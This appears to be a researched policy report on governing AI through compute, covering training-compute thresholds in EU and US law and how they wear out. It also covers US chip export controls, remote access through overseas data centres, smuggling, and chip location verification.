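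People also have different reasons to escape different controls. The factory in the earlier example built its own workshop because the supplier's demands had become burdensome. Monitoring gives people less reason to leave as long as the burden is small and nobody uses the results against them. If the results are used against them, they may avoid monitoring, for instance by running a downloaded model on their own computer.

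One control can both inform an overseer and let it cut off supply, because measuring a resource also yields information. An electricity company has to meter its customers in order to bill them. From the readings, it can also tell which houses are empty and which contain something that runs day and night, and it may be able to disconnect them. A cloud company also bills by use, so it can monitor customers and cut them off in the same way. But Scott's warning applies to both companies, since a meter measures how much a customer uses but not what for.

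Monitoring can also fail while the power to cut off access remains. If a customer splits a large training run between several accounts under different names, the cloud company can still close all of them but may not realise that it should. If the customer moves to a foreign cloud company instead, the home government may lose both its view of the customer and its ability to cut the customer off.

Monitoring depends on resources that others may withhold. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied documents from twelve African projects that evaluated AI and from three international testing exercises. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the compute, data, funding and model access it needs. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's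 AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself. They count a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but count free computing credits as only partly its own because the provider can withdraw them. Outside evaluators at AI firms have the same problem if the firm decides how much they can see.

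## The argument that compute is the input easiest to control

Outside evaluators often rely on donated computing because nobody can run a large model without chips. Developers need far more of them, and the best-known case for governing AI through compute starts from that need. Sastry and colleagues made it in 2024. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
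2. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a concentrated supply chain produces it.
3. Data and algorithms, the other technical inputs, mostly lack these properties.
4. So compute is the best input through which to govern AI.

The main evidence for the first premise is scaling laws. These formulas, fitted to experiments, relate a model's error in predicting text to the compute and data used to train it and its number of weights. The error falls smoothly as all three rise. Developers have invested heavily in the expectation that this pattern will hold. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of that growth came from higher spending.

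The second premise rests on chips being physical. Even without cooling, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it, and two users can't use the same processing capacity at once. By contrast, the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s because people can copy an idea for free. Chips also have known speeds and memory sizes, so an inspector can count them and calculate their total capacity. A buyer who loses access to the supply chain can't quickly replace it, because ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In Emerson's terms, developers want compute badly and have few other places to get it.

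These properties show that governing compute is feasible, but not that it is necessary. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governments could instead regulate finished models, as they regulate cars. But they argue that product rules would miss the worst cases. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so an overseer can't find every copy once someone has published or stolen the weights. Some models could also do great harm from one small deployment, even inside the developer, for instance by designing a pathogen that someone then circulates. An overseer would therefore have to act during development, and compute is the input that makes large-scale development visible.

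This is a good argument for overseeing development. It favours compute only if the third premise holds, and the paper's own ratings make that premise a matter of degree. Compute scores "high" on all four properties. Data and algorithms both score "low" on detectability but "medium" on quantifiability. On excludability, data scores "medium" and algorithms "low". A developer can keep either secret, but only until somebody publishes or steals it. The ratings are the team's judgement rather than measurements, but the gap between compute and the other two inputs is widest, and easiest to believe, on detectability.

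### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for control over compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could report customers who use a great deal of compute, and states could keep an international register of AI chips. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made a start by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters.

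Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise compute for safety research, spread it across more countries, restrict it for everyone to slow development, or pool it with other governments in a joint project. Enforcement means using compute to make developers follow rules, most simply by cutting off those who break them. More speculative proposals would build limits into the hardware, for example by restricting how many chips can work together. In Hood's terms, visibility is a detector, while allocation and enforcement are effectors.

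The team disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable, but they recommended exempting small-scale computing, because monitoring it would intrude on people's privacy. They also recommended reserving compute controls for risks where acting after the harm would be too late.

Each use depends on the four properties, and some of those are weaker than they appear in the summary. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they don't show whether its computers are training a language model or storing photographs. An owner might put one underground, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer by 2024. If developers learn to train one model across many scattered sites, no single site would have to stand out. A government can exclude users from compute only where it has authority over whoever holds the chips, and cutting buyers off gives them a reason to develop other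 suppliers.

Governments can use compute in two ways, and the difference matters for most of the criticism. A government that withholds chips restricts developers' access to compute. When a law imposes duties on models above a certain amount of training compute, compute only determines which models the law covers. The developer keeps its chips, and the duties rest on ordinary legal authority. Either use can fail while the other still works.

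### Counting the operations in a training run

A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two facts about it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this purpose, parameters are the weights. A token is a word or part of a word. To predict one token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2 operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more operations per weight.

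Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, figures close to those Meta published in 2024 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Then:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A cloud company can estimate the same total without knowing anything about the model. If it rented out 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and they achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, then:

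16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 5.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 65 days

An overseer who has the developer's figure and the cloud company's bill can compare them, which makes a large understatement risky.

The rule of thumb is less reliable for newer training methods. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, and only those weights count in the formula. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and the developer rewards good attempts, the model generates much of its own training data, and the formula leaves out the computation used to generate it. A legal threshold therefore has to specify which computation counts.

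### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that the count is cumulative, covering pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Developers plan and reserve compute well before they train, so they can't easily claim that they didn't expect to reach the threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, they should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

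California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold and the same rule about later training. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

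| Law | Training compute above | Other route or test | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can designate a model of equivalent capability or impact | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office from 2028 |

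The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore be above the European threshold and below both American ones.

The American laws use compute to define a frontier developer and revenue to determine how much that developer must do. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires any frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. New York first defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A revenue test doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper, but it may be a poor guide to danger because it exempts well-funded companies with little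 revenue from the additional duties.

### How quickly a threshold wears out

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time until it has fallen tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log10(yearly factor)

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about 1.3 years. A model with that ability would then be below the American thresholds and at the European one, and would soon fall below that too.

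*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a factor of 2.8 a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That interval corresponds to yearly factors of 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A yearly factor of six is slightly above that range. The study measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall at quite a different rate.

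Prices fall even faster because chips also improve. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much processing each year. Combined with the 2.8, this cuts the cost of reaching a given level about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 1.7 years. They assume that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. That figure shouldn't go into the formula for a training threshold, because it concerns use rather than training and partly reflects competition between sellers.

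As the leading developers' training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, including some whose abilities have become ordinary, while missing smaller models with abilities that once needed 10^26 FLOP. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on which danger legislators fear. If they fear one known ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, they have to lower it as that ability takes less compute, and it will eventually cover universities and small firms. If they fear abilities that no model has yet shown, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow, so a single threshold can't address both dangers. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when algorithms or hardware improve enough to make that necessary, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them.

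### Improving a model after training

A compute threshold applies to the computation done before a model is in use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three kinds of "non-model gains", their term for ways of gaining ability without improving the underlying model.

A model achieves inference gain by spending more compute on each answer, either taking more intermediate steps or combining many attempts. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks but used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

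These extra attempts take little compute for one person. Running the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts take 8 × 10^16, which is less than a four-hundred-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A hundredfold increase would be ruinous for a company serving millions of people, but an attacker who needs a few good answers would hardly notice it.

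AI systems can gain capability from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to break up long tasks. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code to misuse it. Good scaffolds take skill to build, but once someone publishes a design, others can copy it freely.

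Asset gain comes from something the model's developer doesn't have, such as secret data on weapons or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. It is hard to know how large such gains are in secret work, and only a few actors, mostly governments, hold such assets.

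Nine of the eleven people who wrote this paper work at Google DeepMind, a company with an interest in spreading duties beyond model developers. They say that rules for developers should stay, though, and their examples don't depend on their policy advice. The examples weaken the case for using training compute to measure ability more than the case for controlling chips. If ability comes increasingly from inference, chips become more valuable after training, and a supplier who can withhold them loses no leverage. Systems gain and asset gain are harder for a chip supplier to affect, because a scaffold or a secret dataset may need little extra hardware.

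*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways around a training threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune someone else's smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a small model into a larger one. Ansari also suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment, and the examples from Goemans and colleagues show that extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only within limits.

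Some dangerous AI systems need little compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small low-power computers. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They argue that American officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, and so ended up debating compute itself instead of the danger it was meant to indicate. These military examples don't refute Sastry and colleagues, who had left narrow military models to other policies, but they do show that a model below the compute threshold can still be dangerous.

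### Whether small budgets catch up

The erosion of thresholds concerns a fixed ability. The leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, so they could stay just as far ahead. Gundlach and colleagues argue that they won't. Their model compares a leader, whose spending on training grows about 3.6 times a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on each new model for ever. Both start level, in 2017, and both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. A scaling law turns each developer's compute, C, into an error in predicting text:

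error = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks as compute grows, but each doubling reduces it by less than the one before. No amount of compute can bring the total below 1.7.

By the equation, the leader's advantage in error rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending some $340 million on a model and the meek developer is still spending $1,000. Under an older scaling law, the advantage still peaks, but after about ten years.

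The convergence follows from the form of the equation, since the gap between two developers must eventually close if both approach the same floor. But a small gap in predicting text may still mean a large gap in what the models can do on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Over 100 steps, all of which must succeed, the first finishes 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find, when they model tasks with several steps, that the leader's advantage lasts longer the more steps a task has.

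They also say where the model may not apply. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let developers train on more than a fixed body of human text, so the floor may no longer limit what a model can learn. A slight edge may decide who wins a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender. The assumption that everyone gets the same algorithms at once also looks too strong, since frontier developers keep many of their methods secret.

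Their evidence from real models is mixed. In data from 2025, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run were catching up with the best models on a standard test. When they instead compared models by size, a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. So the data support convergence more strongly for the models people can afford to use than for those they can afford to train.

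If the model is roughly right, the first premise of the compute argument holds for each new ability only for a time. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", when only a few large developers have the ability and an overseer can learn how to handle it. That delay may be all an overseer needs from compute controls, provided someone uses it to prepare.

### A first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, she calls them shortsighted because the relation between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people can add to a model at inference.

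Lennart Heim, one of the main contributors to the 2024 compute paper, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but propose using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need. A first filter can be imprecise, but it has to be cheap, hard to dispute and available early. Training compute meets all three requirements, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Tests of dangerous abilities are too slow and expensive for a regulator to run on every model.

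The defence of the threshold as a filter is a better response to Hooker's point about stability than to her point about inference. A harmless model above the threshold puts its developer through an unnecessary assessment, but a dangerous model below it is never assessed, and no later step can correct that mistake. The defence therefore works only if the filter catches most dangerous models or regulators have another way to reach the rest.

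Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk regardless of how much compute its training took, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. California's law as passed has no equivalent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered with a yearly report to the legislature. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in about two years a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute will be able to do what a model at the threshold does today.

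## Chip export controls and rented computing: the record of compute control

Laws with compute thresholds do not limit how many chips developers can buy. Since October 2022, however, the United States has withheld chips from China, in the largest test so far of how much leverage control over compute gives a government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, decides which chips need a licence and who can get one.

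How well the controls have worked depends on their aim, which people close to the policy describe differently. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that for advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, the first rules largely put that speech into effect. Paul Triolo, a China analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, thinks the goal was the more modest one of slowing China's development of AI, as quoted in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. If the controls only delayed China, they would have met the goal Triolo describes but probably not Sullivan's.

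### What Washington restricted

The October 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. They also applied to some goods that foreign companies made abroad with American technology, and limited the work American citizens could do for China's chip industry. A chip needed a licence only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for Chinese buyers. It calculated as fast as Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reported training V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

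BIS closed this gap with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new rule ignored the speed of a chip's links and relied on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main limit as 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined several small chips to do the work of one restricted chip. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 500 square millimetres of silicon was below the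 main limit but still needed a licence because its density was 8. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Nvidia responded to the new limits by designing the H20, a chip with plenty of fast memory and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, just below the lowest band. A model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory when it answers users' requests (inference), so the H20 was better at this work than one would expect from its TPP.

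In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). The same package added 140 names to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made tools that contain any American-made chip, and it presumes that all of them do. A company outside the United States can therefore need an American licence to sell China a tool that has never been in the United States.

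The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a tiered system, with easy access for 18 countries and national allocations for many others. The rule also contained a control on model weights, which BIS has since withdrawn. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. It was never enforced, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

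A year later the administration loosened the controls on China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case instead of presuming refusal. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which has more than three times the TPP at which the 2023 controls began. The conditions are strict on paper. An American laboratory must test samples, the sales must not delay any American order, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number American customers have received. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

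BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. BIS predicted about 100 additional licence applications a year. But in November 2026 Singh still described Nvidia as having lost access to the Chinese chip market (*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

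### Renting and smuggling

Chinese developers could use the chips without owning them. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The customer receives only results, and the chips stay where they are. The 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not make clear whether that phrase covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them.

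Data-centre operators in South-East Asia took advantage of the uncertainty. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of American AI chips. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in a ChinaTalk discussion, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

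The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued for tighter controls, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh takes these figures from a report by Nikkei Asia. They are projections, and nobody outside the companies can count rented hours directly. But suppose the estimate for 2026 is right, China's compute doubles every year, and the United States manages to cut off every rented chip. China would then have three-quarters of the compute it would otherwise have had, and the time needed to make up the loss would be:

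log2(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months

This probably understates the effect on the best Chinese developers. They rent the newest chips, which they can't buy at home, and a large cluster of new chips is more useful for training than the same total computing power spread across older ones.

Smuggling is harder to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, puts the number of AI chips that entered China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the true number is close to unknown. Prosecutions account for only a small part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Assuming a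 price of $35,000 each, that is about 4,600 chips, or 3 per cent of the central estimate for 2024.

The largest alleged case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that began as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal, but many companies believed that renting them to Chinese customers was allowed.

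Megaspeed denies exporting chips to China. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips, and that its assets grew about ninetyfold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. In The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole*, Megaspeed responds that media claims about its business lack verifiable evidence. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* notes that prosecutors had charged nobody by mid-November 2026. Fast growth and a Chinese founder are reasons to investigate a company, but they don't establish where its chips went. Two governments have spent well over a year on that question without publishing an answer.

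### The remote-access rule

On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced an interim final rule against renting remote access to GPUs. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule applies immediately, while the department collects comments.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates. "Significant" means that the chips those customers can use have a combined total processing performance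 of more than 12 million. Access to 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed the limit, according to the National Law Review article.

A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of this:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 13 months

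10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11 years

A Chinese firm that stayed below the limit could therefore train a model at the European threshold in a little over a year, but training one at the American thresholds would take too long to be practical. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times, because a chip with the same TPP performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

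Models that need well below 10^25 operations can still be trained under the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, not counting earlier experiments, and 750 H100s could supply those in about five months. The limit also matters less for inference. A 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes 8 × 10^14 operations. Even at 10 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s could produce more than 90 such answers a second, or about 8 million a day.

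An obvious way round the limit would be to rent 700 chips in each of several places. BIS anticipated this and added up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection counts as a link. This rule should work fairly well against split training runs, because chips that train one model must keep exchanging results. But a firm that wants to answer users' questions can run a separate copy of the model at each site, and those sites have little need to communicate. Whether BIS would treat them as linked may depend on how the firm divides up the requests.

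An exporter needs a licence if it "knows" of a prohibited use, which in export law includes being aware that one is highly probable. It can no longer protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers, because it must obtain the data centre's own checks on them, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

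The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The data centre may therefore have to find out who its customers' customers are.

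BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and the exporter must report the arrangement. It protects a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on someone knowing what the chips are used for, since the same hardware can train a language model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict the exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

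Separate provisions deal with diversion and with chips that Chinese firms design themselves. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, have fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in a restricted country isn't meant for a data centre.

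### Gaps in the rule

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. A chip that stays in Texas has never been exported, so the rule still lets a Chinese company rent it. American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Johor, so this gap may be less serious than it looks, but only if someone checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models. The reporting duty rested on the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

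BIS may also have lacked the authority to issue part of the rule. Congress gave it power over exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated the sale of computing capacity as a service outside that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill has not become law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered exports for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing, and it advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves, including some that had relied on its earlier guidance.

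The government was divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS may therefore not have wanted the rule it must enforce. Officials will decide applications case by case, so under the same text they could reject nearly all of them or approve them as a formality.

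### Cloud companies as inspectors

Under the rule, data-centre operators have to monitor their customers for the American government. Operators already know how many chips each account controls, but finding a customer's real owner is harder. A Chinese parent can rent through a subsidiary, reseller or broker, none of which needs to mention China in its name. Katten advises operators to screen beneficial owners, collect statements about intended use, add up the compute of related customers across linked sites, and write contracts that let them audit or disconnect a customer.

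A data centre loses money if it discovers that a large customer is Chinese. BIS has tried to outweigh that loss by threatening the data centre's future supply of chips. The threat works only while the data centre wants more American chips, so it is weaker against an operator that has finished building or can buy elsewhere. To make buying elsewhere risky too, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, because Huawei may have made them with American technology.

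Governments that host data centres may not want to help enforce chip controls, because the industry brings them investment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security is considering import restrictions and tougher chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give host governments a reason to cooperate, but also to look for other chip suppliers.

### Checking where a chip is

Paperwork can't show whether a server is still in the building to which Nvidia shipped it. Delay-based location verification is a proposal to find out from the chip itself, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply:

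greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is meant to be in southern Malaysia and receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away (300 × 4 ÷ 2). Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The real delay would be longer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum.

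A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a cheat can delay a reply but can't speed one up. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can also delay it. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to every legitimate data centre. It also needs a key that nobody can extract from the chip, because a smuggler with a copy could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for hardware in China. An owner can also disconnect a chip, and the overseer, knowing only that it has stopped replying, then has to send someone to look.

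Nvidia built location software for its chips in late 2025, but installing it is optional, and smugglers won't do so. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips and require exporters to report signs of diversion. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

More ambitious mechanisms would have the chip itself enforce the controls. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence, so the US government could disable smuggled chips by refusing renewal. Hardware limits on how many chips can work together would hinder large training runs but still allow inference. Nvidia has argued that hackers could exploit any built-in switch, though it also has a commercial interest in opposing one. China's internet regulator raised a similar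 concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built. Buyers who fear that the US government could switch off their chips have another reason to prefer a domestic supplier.

Even perfect location checks would not have revealed the rented computing, because a chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Beijing without leaving its declared location. A regulator has to know who is using the chip, and that information comes from the data centre.

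### Whether the controls worked

Chinese developers' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt them. They still tell Triolo that they prefer Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers haven't been able to meet demand. Some firms make do with a mixture of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, which Triolo thinks won't work at the cutting edge. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who then headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in a low number, and output may have grown since. But companies are unlikely to have moved so much of their work to rented machines abroad if they could have bought enough good chips at home. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University whom Pak interviewed, expects the remote-access rule to raise their costs further and slow them down.

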